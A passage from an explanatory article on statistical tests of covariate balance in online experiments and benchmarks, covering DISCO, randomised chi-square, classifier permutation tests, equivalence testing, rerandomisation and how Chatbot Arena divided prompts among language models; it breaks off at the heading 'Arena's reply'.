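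DISCO uses distances, so categories must be coded as numbers, and the coding can distort the distances. If Chrome is 0, Safari is 1 and "other browsers" is 4, then Chrome is four times as far from "other browsers" as it is from Safari. Using a separate yes-or-no column for each browser avoids this. DISCO also gives a single result for the whole table, so an analyst can't tell from a rejection which columns to investigate.

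### Chi-square tests on random sets of columns

With purely categorical data, an analyst could count every combination of values in each group and run one chi-square test on the counts, but in practice there are far too many combinations. One of Miao and colleagues' simulations has only eight columns, with two to five categories each, but these allow 14,400 combinations for 1,600 visitors, so nearly all the counts would be 0 or 1.

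The randomised chi-square test instead draws a few columns at random, say $C$ of the $m$ available, and runs a chi-square test on the combinations of those columns alone. It repeats this $D$ times with fresh draws. The chance that all $D$ draws miss a given column is

$$\left(1 - \frac{C}{m}\right)^{D}.$$

Drawing 3 of 8 columns ten times, as in that simulation, gives a probability of $(5/8)^{10}$, or about 0.9%. Miao and colleagues approximate the formula by $1 - CD/m$ and say that this works when $C/m$ is small, but it requires $CD/m$ to be small. Here the approximation gives −2.75.

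They also conclude that $C$ and $D$ matter equally, so drawing more often is an easy substitute for drawing more columns. This is roughly true for finding a single bad column, but not for finding an imbalance that exists only in a combination, because the test has to draw all the columns involved at once. With 383 columns and eight per draw, 142 draws give a 95% chance of including a given column. The same chance takes about 7,800 draws for a given pair and about half a million for a given set of three.

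### One threshold for many tests

The randomised chi-square test produces $D$ p-values, many of them from overlapping sets of columns. Comparing each with 0.05 would repeat the baseline's mistake. Bonferroni's correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's procedure starts from the same threshold and relaxes it after each rejection. Both are stricter than necessary if the tests are closely related. For example, if a table contains the same column twice, Bonferroni's correction halves the threshold even though the second column adds no new chance of a false alarm.

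Miao and colleagues use a permutation method based on the smallest p-value, called minP or Westfall–Young. The analyst shuffles the group labels, computes all $D$ p-values and records the smallest. After many shuffles, the 5th percentile of these minima becomes the threshold for every test on the real data. A random split produces at least one p-value below this threshold about 5% of the time, however many tests there are. Duplicating a column doesn't change the minimum, so it doesn't lower the threshold.

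*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) gives a formula that shows how much power can be gained by accounting for dependence between tests. If the tests form $B$ independent blocks, with perfect dependence inside each block, the ideal p-value threshold is $1 - (1-0.05)^{1/B}$. With 100 tests in ten blocks, that is about 0.005, about ten times Bonferroni's 0.0005. In Miao and colleagues' simulations, the permutation threshold detected more faulty splits than Holm's procedure at every strength of imbalance.

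Miao and colleagues also state a theorem that the method limits false alarms to 5% whichever of the null hypotheses are true. But Meinshausen and colleagues write that, in general, the guarantee covers only the case in which all the null hypotheses are true. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024), which applies the method to analysts who try several analyses of the same data, notes the same limit. A broader guarantee holds if the p-values of the true hypotheses have the same joint distribution whether or not the others are false, a condition called subset pivotality.

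The narrower guarantee is enough to decide whether the split was random, because a random split makes every null hypothesis true. The broader guarantee matters when an analyst uses the individual p-values to identify the columns at fault.

### An imbalance that no pair of columns reveals

Testing only pairs of columns would avoid the enormous table of combinations, but it isn't enough, even if every column is binary. Miao and colleagues remark that it would be enough in the binary case because single columns and two-way interactions would then determine the whole distribution, but a small example shows that they don't.

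Suppose we record three yes-or-no covariates for two groups of 800 chatbot users: whether the user is on a phone, is new, and arrived in the evening. In group A, all eight combinations are equally common. In group B, a user arrived in the evening if and only if they are either on a phone or new, but not both (an exclusive-or).

| Phone | New | Evening | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 100 | 200 |
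| no | no | yes | 100 | 0 |
| no | yes | no | 100 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 100 | 200 |
| yes | no | no | 100 | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | 100 | 200 |
| yes | yes | no | 100 | 200 |
| yes | yes | yes | 100 | 0 |

Each group has 400 phone users, 400 new users and 400 evening users. The groups also match on every pair of values: each has 200 new phone users, 200 new evening users, and so on. But all 100 new phone users who arrived in the evening are in group A. If they are unusually hard to please, their ratings will make group A's chatbot look worse than it is.

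The baseline cannot detect this, since each column has the same average in both groups. Chi-square tests on one or two columns give a statistic of 0. On all three columns together, the statistic is about 533, compared with an average of 7 for a random split. The randomised chi-square test detects the difference only if it draws all three columns together. If they were among eight columns, ten random draws of three would have about a 16% chance of including that set at least once.

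Plain logistic regression fails too. At best, it gives every user a probability of one half. Adding the product of each pair of covariates doesn't help, because those products also have the same averages in both groups. Adding the product of all three raises the share of users the model can place correctly from 50% to 75%. A decision tree, which splits the data by one covariate after another, can also reach 75% if it splits on all three. But a tree that stops when a split brings no improvement would stop at the first split.

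DISCO detects the pattern. With $\alpha = 1$, the average distance is about 1.12 both within group A and between the groups, but only 1.06 within group B, where any two users either match completely or differ in exactly two properties. These distances give $F_1 \approx 22$, whereas a random split would give about 1.

The mistake in the remark probably comes from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, which averages and pairwise correlations determine completely. Dai, Ding and Wahba (2013), in *Multivariate Bernoulli distribution*, point out that binary variables differ because their joint distribution also has terms for sets of three or more variables. *Higher-Order Interactions and Their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence beyond Shannon-Information* (2022) adds that each of these terms can vary freely, so information about pairs cannot determine them. Miao and colleagues themselves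 observe, just before their remark, that two distributions can have the same two-way interactions but differ in a three-way one, and this is also true for columns with two categories.

### What each test detected in simulations

Miao and colleagues compared the tests on four simulated groups of 100 rows, with ten columns of four categories each. Three groups came from the same distribution, with all categories equally likely and all columns independent. The fourth group differed in one of two ways.

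One set of simulations changed the category frequencies in some columns. The mildest version changed the four probabilities from 25% each to 30, 25, 25 and 20%, and the strongest to 50, 20, 20 and 10%. The one-column baseline did well in these simulations. Of the other three tests, DISCO and the propensity-score test had more power than the randomised chi-square test.

In the other set, the fourth group's category frequencies stayed the same but its columns became dependent on one another. Miao and colleagues created this dependence by sorting each column and then shifting it ten rows relative to the one before. To weaken it, they re-shuffled 40% or 80% of each column. The baseline had little power, and the randomised chi-square test was clearly the best. This kind of imbalance was harder to detect with every method, and power rose substantially only when many columns were involved.

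These results concern dependence that shows up in pairs of columns and provide little evidence about patterns like the exclusive-or. For tables of moderate width, Miao and colleagues suggest drawing between a tenth and a fifth of the columns each time. With ten columns, that means at most two per draw, which is too few to reveal a three-way pattern.

The number of columns also affected the ranking. When Miao and colleagues widened the table from 10 to 50 columns and kept a fifth of them unbalanced, DISCO and the propensity-score test gained power because more columns contributed evidence. The randomised chi-square test gained almost no power because it was still just as likely to pick an unbalanced column.

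DISCO's guarantee is for large groups, and its power can be low at ordinary sizes. Miao and colleagues report that both DISCO and the propensity-score test had very low power to distinguish two normal distributions with the same average but different spreads, even in a single column. The randomised chi-square test did well after they cut the values into bins half a unit wide.

### Morning visitors and evening visitors

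The paper's most realistic simulation imitates a fault in an online shop in California. For two hours in the morning, almost all visitors go to group A. To even out the totals, the experimenter then sends most of the evening's visitors to group B. Comparing the group sizes would not reveal the fault, because each group ends up with 800 visitors. But more of the morning's visitors are unemployed, because employed people and students are busy then.

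The paper's main text gives probabilities for group B that add up to 110%, but its appendix gives a consistent set. There, group A is 30% students, 30% employed and 40% unemployed, and group B is 40% students, 30% employed and 30% unemployed. The columns for age, gender, income, earlier visits and earlier purchases depend directly or indirectly on employment. For instance, 80% of unemployed visitors are over 50, so the over-50s make up about 36% of group A and 28% of group B. Area and browser are independent of everything else.

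The propensity-score test detected the fault in 93 of 100 simulated datasets, DISCO in 91 and the randomised chi-square test in 87. With so few datasets, each detection rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so these results do not establish a ranking.

It also doesn't show that the shop needed to test many columns jointly. Miao and colleagues left the baseline out of this comparison because it had done poorly on dependent columns. But the fault also changes the frequencies in individual columns, most of all in employment. With an ordinary chi-square test on each of the eight columns and a threshold of 0.05/8, the employment column alone would have been enough to detect the fault roughly 95% of the time.

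Miao and colleagues see the randomised chi-square test as useful because it helps identify the unbalanced columns. In their simulations, it rejected sets of columns containing employment 163 times and sets containing age 85 times, while the other unbalanced columns had between 43 and 50 rejections each. But area had 28 rejections and browser had 23, even though both were perfectly balanced, presumably because the test drew them in the same sets as employment. An analyst should therefore treat the counts as a rough guide and test the suspicious columns separately.

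### Adobe's anonymous columns

Miao and colleagues also applied the tests to real data from a company that used Adobe's service to personalise recommendations. Such a service needs a randomly chosen comparison group to measure whether its recommendations help. Each of the two groups had 5,055 rows and 383 columns, with 2 to 50 categories per column. All three tests rejected the hypothesis that the groups had the same distribution.

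The randomised chi-square test also found sets of columns with especially large differences between the two groups. One set of eight columns had 50 combinations of values, and one of the 15 most frequent combinations was about three times as common in one group as in the other.

Miao and colleagues could not take the diagnosis further because Adobe, to protect privacy, did not tell them what the columns meant or how it had collected the data. They knew that columns 57, 196, 239, 248, 260, 271, 342 and 374 were out of balance together, but not whether these recorded browsers, countries or purchases.

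A faulty split is one possible explanation. Another is that some columns recorded page views or purchases after the split, which the recommendations could have changed. A third is that the same visitor appeared in several rows. The tests assume that rows are independent, and shuffling rows one by one produces too low a threshold if the real system assigned whole visitors. Miao and colleagues could have checked the second and third explanations with the date on which each column was recorded and an identifier for each visitor.

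### Letting any classifier serve

Miao and colleagues found the propensity-score test weak against dependent columns, but that is a limitation of the classifier they chose. Plain logistic regression adds up the separate contributions of the columns, so it can't represent a pattern that exists only in a combination. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov's classification permutation test keeps the same basic idea but lets the analyst use any classifier. The analyst trains it to predict the group, measures how well it does, and repeats the training on shuffled labels. The p-value is the share of shuffles on which the classifier does at least as well as on the real labels. (The formula printed in the 2019 article has this inequality the wrong way round.)

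The choice of classifier does not affect the false-positive rate, but it largely determines the power. In one simulation, Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov compared two groups of 50 units on three covariates. Each covariate had the same distribution in both groups, but the covariates were correlated in one group and independent in the other. Plain logistic regression did poorly at detecting this imbalance. Logistic regression with pairwise products of the covariates did best, and random forests, which combine many decision trees, also did well. The energy test, a close relative of DISCO, was considerably less sensitive to this imbalance than to a difference in averages, in line with what Miao and colleagues found.

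Hidden imbalances like this also occur in real data. The political scientist Jason Lyall studied whether bombing villages in Chechnya led to more insurgent attacks. He matched bombed villages with similar villages that weren't bombed, and checked eight covariates one at a time. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov reproduce a balance table that applies three tests to each covariate, and its smallest p-value is 0.245. But their permutation test clearly rejected the hypothesis that bombing was as good as random, both with random forests and with logistic regression that included pairwise products. The energy test did not detect the imbalance, with a p-value of 0.28.

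They then used the trained classifier to find the source. Population, elevation and distance to the nearest village came top in a variable-importance plot, which ranks covariates by how much they contribute to the predictions. None of these predicted bombing on its own, but the product of elevation and distance did. So a classifier-based test can show which columns led to a rejection, an advantage that Miao and colleagues credit only to the randomised chi-square test.

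A test based on predicted labels can fail when the groups differ greatly in size. Suppose a company sends 90% of users to its current chatbot and 10% to a new one, and a fault makes German speakers 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. A German speaker has only a 31% chance of being in the new chatbot's group. A good classifier will therefore predict "current" for everyone, whether the labels are real or shuffled, so the test has no power to detect the fault. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov (2016) warn of this problem in the preprint of their article.

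The 2019 version instead recommends scoring the classifier by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each unit's actual group. In the chatbot example, the probability of being in the new group is 31% for German speakers and 7% for everyone else. The score reflects that difference even though both probabilities are below one half. The classifier still has to learn the difference from a small group. *From Imbalance to Evidence* (2026) develops classifier tests for groups of very unequal size, but it has to assume that the trained classifier performs nearly as well as the ideal one it is meant to approximate.

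The analyst must also shuffle the labels the same way the original procedure assigned them. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov show this with matched pairs of students at two-year and four-year colleges. When they shuffled labels across all students, the groups looked more alike than expected by chance, but when they shuffled only within pairs, the covariates predicted the type of college better than chance. If the support-chatbot company shuffled its German and English questions separately, a permutation test should do so too. If a website assigns users to groups, the test should give all of a user's requests the same label.

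The test's main practical drawback is computing time. With 500 shuffles, 100 units and three covariates, it took about one second with logistic regression and 20 seconds with random forests. The energy test took about a hundredth of a second. With 500 units and 1,000 covariates, random forests took about an hour. A site with millions of visitors would need a faster classifier or a sample of its traffic.

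An analyst who can choose the classifier can also try several and report only the one that gives the result they want. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov suggest a standard combination of a random forest and a logistic regression. When there are more covariates than units, they suggest a version of logistic regression designed for many covariates. They combine the two p-values into one and use permutation again to set its threshold. In their simulations, such combinations did nearly as well as the best single classifier, or better. They advise researchers to report any other classifiers they tried and to keep the ordinary table that compares the groups one covariate at a time.

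## What may be concluded when a balance check passes or fails

Some statisticians think nobody should run balance checks on a properly randomised experiment. They mostly have medical trials in mind, where the assignment usually comes from a well-tested random-number generator. Faults are more common in online experiments, so a failed check there is better evidence that something went wrong.

### The case against testing

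In *Testing for baseline balance in clinical trials* (1994), the statistician Stephen Senn objected to balance checks when the experimenters know that a random procedure assigned the patients. The null hypothesis is then true, so every rejection is a false alarm. The groups will still differ by chance, but the p-value does not show whether the difference matters for the results.

Imai, King and Stuart (2008), in *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*, agree with Senn and quote the one use he allows for a balance check, which is to examine the randomisation process. Anyone who then finds a significant imbalance should conclude that somebody manipulated the assignment or made a mistake.

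Imai and colleagues also object to using p-values to measure balance, because p-values depend on the number of units as well as on the difference between the groups. They use data on 428 students at a school with a programme to reduce dropouts and 434 at a comparison school. The two schools' earlier mathematics scores differed, with a t-statistic of 3.7 (values above about 2 are conventionally significant). When they deleted students from the comparison school at random, the difference in scores stayed the same on average, but the t-statistic fell to 1.6. The schools would therefore have passed a balance check only because there were fewer students.

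Mutz, Pemantle and Pham (2017), in *The perils of balance testing in experimental design*, are more concerned with what researchers do after the check. Many adjust their results for whichever covariates are unbalanced. The usual p-values don't account for this step, and it gives researchers room to pick a convenient analysis. Mutz and colleagues report simulations in which neither the treatment nor any covariate affected the outcome. Among results with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10, adjusting for a single well-chosen covariate lowered the p-value below 0.05 in about half of cases with 50 subjects and a fifth with 400. A covariate that failed a balance check was about three times as likely as an average one to have this effect.

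Throwing out experiments that fail the check does little good either. Mutz and colleagues consider a covariate that has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, and use 5% thresholds for both the result and the balance check. Of every 1,000 experiments on a useless treatment, 50 give a false positive. The balance check removes about four of these, but it would remove 2.5 even if the covariate had nothing to do with the outcome. It also removes roughly one in 20 true findings.

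### When the shuffle is in doubt

Mutz and colleagues make their argument about "clean" experiments, in which randomisation took place, subjects received their assigned treatments, and the treatment did not affect who dropped out. They accept that balance tests can be useful when one of these conditions fails. But they know of only one experiment in which such a test helped detect faulty randomisation, and say that a description of the procedure would have been enough in most other cases.

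Online experiments often have a different kind of fault. At MSN and eBay, the system assigned users correctly, but a bot filter and slow redirects then removed some of them from one group. Neither experiment was clean in Mutz and colleagues' sense, but inspecting only the random-number generator would not have revealed the problem. IDinsight, an organisation that evaluates development programmes, recommends balance tests as a quick check for obvious bugs in the code and warns against reading more into them.

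How strongly a failed check suggests a bug depends on how common bugs are. Suppose that 6% of splits are broken, which is about the share of Microsoft's tests with a sample ratio mismatch, and that the check detects 90% of broken splits with a threshold of 0.05. Out of 10,000 splits, 600 are broken and the check flags 540 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,400 sound splits, or 470. The chance that a flagged split is really broken is therefore 540 in 1,010, or 53%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of splits that are broken and $\alpha$ is the threshold, then

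$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\pi \times \text{power}}{\pi \times \text{power} + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}.$$

With a threshold of 0.001 and 80% power, the check flags 480 broken splits and about 9 sound ones, so a flagged split has a 98% chance of being broken. A stricter threshold can reduce power below 80%. In a simple comparison of two groups, a check that detects a fault 90% of the time at a threshold of 0.05 would detect it only 48% of the time at 0.001. Even with 48% power, 97% of failures would reflect real faults.

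The 53% is an average over all p-values below 0.05, many of them tiny. A p-value of exactly 0.04 is much weaker evidence, and in the same two-group comparison it raises the probability of a fault from 6% to only about 11%.

Much of the disagreement between medical statisticians and web experimenters may come from different beliefs about $\pi$. If only one split in 1,000 is broken, a check that fails at the 0.05 threshold with 90% power has a 1.8% chance of indicating a real fault, and one that fails at 0.001 with 80% power has a 44% chance. Someone whose splits are this reliable has good reason to ignore a p-value of 0.03 for one covariate, but a team with Microsoft's record should investigate a p-value of 0.0001.

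### A pass on a small test set

If 6% of splits are broken, passing a check with 90% power lowers the probability of a fault to 0.7%. A pass on a small benchmark lowers it less, because the check has less power. Suppose a benchmark has two halves of 250 questions each, and a faulty procedure draws one half from a population with 20% German questions and the other from a population with 25%. The standard error of the difference between the halves is about 3.7 percentage points, so the true difference of 5 points is 1.34 standard errors. Rejection at the 0.05 level takes 1.96, so the check has about a 27% chance of detecting the fault. A pass then lowers the probability of a fault only from 6% to 4.7%. For 80% power, each half would need about 1,100 questions.

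The undetected imbalance can still affect scores. If a model answers 80% of English questions correctly but only 40% of German ones, its average score is 72% on the first half and 70% on the second. The shift is the difference in the share of German questions multiplied by the difference in accuracy, or 0.05 × 40 = 2 points. That could reverse the ranking of two models tested on different halves.

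*An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests* (Hartman and Hidalgo, 2018) discusses a common defence of low-power checks. A small sample makes both imbalance and differences in outcomes hard to detect, so the imbalance is unlikely to produce a significant result. This is true of the benchmark, where the standard error of a score on 250 questions is about 2.8 points, more than the shift. But Hartman and Hidalgo point out that the defence fails if the researcher hopes to find no difference. A developer who wants to show that a cheaper model is as good as an expensive one could easily pass both the balance check and the comparison of scores by using a small test set.

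Wong argues that if a balance check has enough power and doesn't reject, the experimenter can conclude that the experiment is healthy. If 6% of splits are broken and the check has 80% power, a split that passes has about a 1.3% chance of being broken. This result covers only faults that would show up in the recorded covariates and are at least as large as the one used to calculate the power.

### Tiny differences in huge samples

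In very large experiments, by contrast, a balance check can fail because of an imbalance too small to affect the results much. Suppose two chatbots are each assigned 5 million users, and German speakers make up 10.0% of one group and 10.1% of the other. The p-value for this difference is about one in seven million. But even if German speakers are 40 percentage points less likely to be satisfied than other users, the imbalance changes overall satisfaction by only 0.04 percentage points.

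Hartman and Hidalgo give an example from a study of voting in Los Angeles, where officials had closed some polling places and sent voters elsewhere. The researchers wanted to know whether a longer journey discouraged people from voting, so the voters who were reassigned and those who weren't had to have lived about equally far from their polling places before the change. The distances differed by 0.034 miles (about 60 yards), which the researchers called "highly significant" but "substantively rather small".

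The two examples call for different responses. Nobody had assigned the Los Angeles voters at random, so only the size of the difference mattered. The chatbot experiment was meant to have a random split, which would almost never produce such a small p-value, so something has gone wrong. The fault may be worse than its effect on language suggests, as in the earlier example of a bot filter that reversed a result by removing 1% of one group.

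### Testing for equivalence

Hartman and Hidalgo argue that researchers who want to show that two groups are similar should use an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, which is the largest difference they would consider negligible. The null hypothesis is that the groups differ by at least this margin, so rejecting it is evidence that they are similar. A small sample makes this test harder to pass.

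The simplest method uses two one-sided tests. One tests whether the difference is above the lower margin, and the other whether it is below the upper margin. The groups count as equivalent if both p-values are below 0.05, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margins. Hartman and Hidalgo recommend a related version of the t-test with more power in small samples.

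Miao and colleagues call their method for checking web traffic an "Equivalence Test" in their paper's title, but the method tests for differences, so passing it does not establish equivalence.

If both halves of the 500-question benchmark contain exactly 50 German questions, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in the share of German questions runs from −5.9 to +5.9 percentage points, so even a perfect match would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. The test assesses the procedure that produced the halves, which might have a bias that didn't show this time. By Imai and colleagues' reasoning, the failure is irrelevant to the scores on these particular halves, because both contain the same number of German questions and the language mix can't favour either one.

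Hartman and Hidalgo prefer margins based on knowledge of the subject. Otherwise they suggest the effect the researcher claims to have found, measured in standard deviations, or a default of 0.36. The default would be far too wide for the benchmark. When 20% of questions are German, the standard deviation is 40 percentage points, so the default allows a difference of about 14 points in the share of German questions. With a 40-point gap in accuracy between German and other questions, that would change the score by almost 6 points. To keep the change below 1 point, the margin would have to be 2.5 points. Each half would then need about 4,400 questions for an 80% chance of passing, even if there were no true difference.

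Hartman and Hidalgo acknowledge that their defaults don't guarantee any limit on bias. They recommend also reporting the smallest margin at which the groups would pass, so that readers can judge it themselves. For the Los Angeles voters, that margin was 61 yards, well inside the 98 yards they had allowed.

Bilinski and Hatfield (2018), in *Seeking evidence of absence*, agree that failing to find a violation is poor evidence that there is none, but they find that equivalence tests have low power to rule out many violations that would matter in practice. They suggest using sensitivity analyses instead, to calculate how much the conclusion would change under violations of different sizes. This seems the better choice for a small benchmark, because the developer doesn't have to prove that an imbalance is absent. For example, they could calculate that a 5-point imbalance would change the score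 by 2 points, and compare that with the gap between two models.

### Finding the fault and starting again

If a check fails at a strict threshold, the first step is to look for the cause. If the company saved its code and the random seed, the number that determines the shuffle, it can run the code again and compare the new assignments with the recorded ones. A mismatch means the groups in the data aren't the ones the code produced. If the assignments match, either the code isn't random or something changed the groups later, such as a filter that removed some users.

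Engineers can sometimes repair the data, as the MSN team did by correcting its bot filter. Otherwise, the safest response is to fix the fault and repeat the experiment. Repeating a benchmark test only requires shuffling the questions and training the model again, but repeating a live-traffic experiment can mean waiting weeks for new users. Analysts may therefore prefer to adjust the live-traffic results they already have.

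### Adjusting for a covariate

*Leveraging covariate adjustments at scale in online A/B testing* (2023) distinguishes a correctly assigned experiment that is unbalanced by chance from one in which faulty logic sends certain kinds of users to one arm more often. In the first case, the ordinary analysis is already valid and covariate adjustment makes it more precise, but in the second, the ordinary analysis is invalid and the adjustment has to remove the bias.

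Suppose the support-chatbot company replaced its old chatbot with a new one on 1 March. The old chatbot answered 20 German and 180 English questions in January and February, and the new one answered 80 German and 120 English questions in March and April. To compare their ratings on the same mix of languages, the company can give more weight to the old chatbot's German conversations. Diaz and Kelly (2016), in *To Balance or Not to Balance?*, give the formula for the weight,

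$$W = \frac{e}{1-e},$$

where $e$ is the propensity score, here the probability that a question went to the new chatbot given its language. For German questions $e$ is 0.8 and the weight is 4, and for English ones $e$ is 0.4 and the weight is 2/3. The old chatbot's 20 German conversations now count as 80 and its 180 English ones as 120, the same mix as the new chatbot's.

This gives the right answer only under conditions that a random split would have satisfied automatically. One is that the analyst has recorded everything that affects both the assignment and the outcome. In Diaz and Kelly's example, people who search for pickup trucks are more likely both to see an advertisement for one and to buy one. Without a record of those searches, an analyst would overestimate the advertisement's effect.

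The other condition is common support, which means that every kind of unit in the treatment group had some chance of being in the control group. The company's data meet this condition for language but not for month, because the old chatbot answered no questions in March or April. If the customers who arrived after the German shop opened were more impatient, no weighting of earlier conversations could correct for that difference. Mutz and colleagues conclude that after most such failures, "No amount of control variables will render it analyzable as experimental data". The adjusted result may still be useful, but it depends on assumptions that a balance check can't confirm.

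If the shuffle was sound, Senn advises choosing, before the experiment, the covariates likely to predict the outcome and adjusting for them whether or not they are balanced. A chance imbalance can matter even in a valid experiment. Suppose the treatment has no effect and a covariate has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome. If the covariate is just unbalanced enough to have a p-value of 0.05, an unadjusted test of the treatment gives a false positive about 8% of the time, compared with 4% if the covariate is perfectly balanced. The nominal 5% rate is an average over all possible shuffles.

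These rates are the same for any reasonably large sample, because as the sample grows, the imbalance needed for a p-value of 0.05 shrinks as fast as the margin of error. *Covariate imbalance and random allocation in clinical trials* (Senn, 1989) likewise concludes that imbalance affects false positives as much in large studies as in small ones. *Randomisation in Clinical Trials* (Senn, 2026) adds that if we knew all the potential confounding factors were balanced, the conventional analysis would be wrong, because its margin of error allows for imbalances that don't exist.

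Mutz and colleagues prove that adjusting for a covariate improves the estimate only if

$$T > \frac{1}{N(1-r^2)}.$$

$T$ compares how much of the variation in the outcome the covariate explains with how much remains unexplained, $N$ is the number of subjects, and $r$ is the correlation between the covariate and the assignment. Greater imbalance raises the threshold, so they conclude that a failed balance check is not a reason to adjust. But with 500 subjects, an $r$ of 0.1 is enough to fail a check at the 0.05 level and raises the threshold only from 0.002 to 0.00202. Their proof also implies that, for a covariate well above the threshold, the benefit of adjusting grows with the imbalance. Both results support deciding in advance to adjust for covariates that predict the outcome.

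### Stratifying before the split

The company can prevent a chance imbalance in language by stratifying (also called blocking), which means shuffling the German and English questions separately. Imai and colleagues show that, except in very small samples, this never makes the estimate less precise than simple randomisation, even if the experimenter chooses irrelevant covariates. The gain can be modest, however. If 20% of a chatbot's users are German speakers, and 40% of them are satisfied compared with 80% of other users, stratifying by language reduces the variance of the comparison by about 13%, which is about as useful as having 15% more users.

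Imai and colleagues say that failing to stratify by a relevant covariate may be a "huge missed opportunity", but Senn (2026) says that balancing does nothing for validity and usually improves precision only slightly. He also points out that most medical trials recruit patients one at a time, so nobody can sort them into balanced groups beforehand. Live users also arrive one at a time, but the questions in a benchmark are all available before the split, so stratifying them takes almost no effort.

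### Redrawing until the check passes

Another option is rerandomisation, in which the experimenter shuffles repeatedly until the groups are balanced enough. In *Rerandomization to improve covariate balance in experiments* (2012), Morgan and Rubin require the experimenter to set the criterion before the first shuffle. A common criterion is a limit on the Mahalanobis distance, which combines the differences between the groups' covariate averages into one number and accounts for correlations between the covariates. A stricter limit gives better balance but takes more shuffles, as *Rerandomization under Interference* (2026) explains.

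Imai and colleagues call rerandomization an inefficient form of blocking, because the experimenter could have drawn directly from the acceptable splits. It is more practical than blocking when there are too many covariates to stratify by all of them. It may also make the results harder to manipulate later. *Rerandomization for covariate balance mitigates p-hacking caused by strategically selecting covariates* (2025) finds that when the covariates are balanced, analyses that adjust for different sets of them tend to give similar p-values, so a researcher gains less by choosing among the analyses.

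Redrawing rules out some splits, which changes the later analysis. Suppose the company accepts a split of its 400 questions only if the test group has between 45 and 55 German ones. About four in five shuffles qualify. If accuracy differs by 40 points between German and other questions, chance variation in the number of German questions gives the test score a standard deviation of about 0.9 points under ordinary shuffling, but only 0.6 points after redrawing. The usual formula is still based on 0.9, so its margin of error is too wide and the company may miss real effects.

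A permutation test needs the same correction. Morgan and Rubin say the analyst should discard any simulated shuffle that would have failed the original criterion. Alternatively, the analyst can adjust for the covariates in the analysis. *A randomization-based theory for preliminary testing of covariate balance in controlled trials* shows that in large samples, one such adjusted analysis gives valid confidence intervals with the same formula as under ordinary randomisation.

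Redrawing can also hide a bug. If a faulty program produces splits that fail the check 90% of the time, it will take ten attempts on average to produce one that passes. That split will look balanced on the recorded covariates, but the fault may still affect things that nobody recorded. A program that redraws automatically should count the splits it rejects, because with a sound shuffle and a threshold of 0.001, the chance of three failures in a row is only one in a billion.

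## Chatbot Arena: how users' prompts were shared among language models

Chatbot Arena is a public website that uses live traffic to rank hundreds of language models from competing companies, whereas the companies in the earlier examples mostly compared two versions of their own product. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for one answer or calls a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, launched the site in May 2023. A company now runs it, at first as LMArena and more recently as Arena. Arena (2026) reports over 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes.

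Chatbot Arena calls each comparison between two models a battle. Each prompt is a unit, and the pair of models that answers it is the group to which it is assigned. Different models answer different prompts, so a fair ranking depends partly on how the site assigns them.

### From votes to scores

A model's win rate is a poor score by itself, because it depends on the opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and sets

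$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}}.$$

The site's software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The published score is a rescaled strength,

$$\text{score}_i = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\beta_i,$$

so a model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of their battles. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), which announced the switch to this method, explains that a tie counts as half a win for each model.

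The formula can also be used to rank models that have never been paired in a battle. If A beats B in 60% of battles, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, then A should beat C with odds of 3 to 1, or 75% of the time. The standard error of a model's score after $n$ votes against evenly matched opponents is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes.

Real votes don't follow the formula exactly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million public votes and found that the stronger of two closely related models wins more often than their scores imply. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. Correcting for this hardly changes the order of the leaderboard. But if one strength per model can't fit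 every pair, the fitted strengths are a compromise that depends on which pairs the site serves most often.

### Which models received the prompts

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how Chatbot Arena divides its traffic among models. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of those models seemed to be getting few battles.

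The researchers ran a script to find out which models the site was serving. It took part in 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. In each battle, it asked both models to identify themselves, followed up with a very easy question, and voted for a tie. The site discards votes on battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the scores.

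A model's sampling rate is the share of a day's battles in which it appears. For each provider, Singh and colleagues report the highest rate any of its models reached on a day with at least 100 recorded battles. This peak was 34% for OpenAI (34 of 100 battles on 28 February) and Google (52 of 152 on 31 January). It was 22% for xAI and 18% for Meta, but only 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up (5 of 151 on 9 March).

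Peak rates exaggerate the differences between providers, because a provider with more models has more chances of an unusually high day. Suppose 40 models were active and the site picked them equally often, so each appeared in 5% of battles. With 150 recorded battles a day, a provider with ten models would typically reach a peak of about 11% over 40 days, and a provider with one model on the site for ten days would reach about 8%. But chance can't explain a peak of 34%. The figure for Reka is much less certain, since five battles in 151 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 8%.

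Singh and colleagues also counted the battles of 243 public models between 3 March and 23 April 2025. They describe 205 of these models as silently retired because those models averaged ten battles or fewer. The site's code listed only 47 models as retired, and the 205 seem to include some of these. Singh and colleagues write that 64% of the silently retired models were open-weight or open-source, which is consistent with their other percentages only if the site had officially retired about 40 of the 205. That leaves about 165 models retired without notice.

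### Arena's reply

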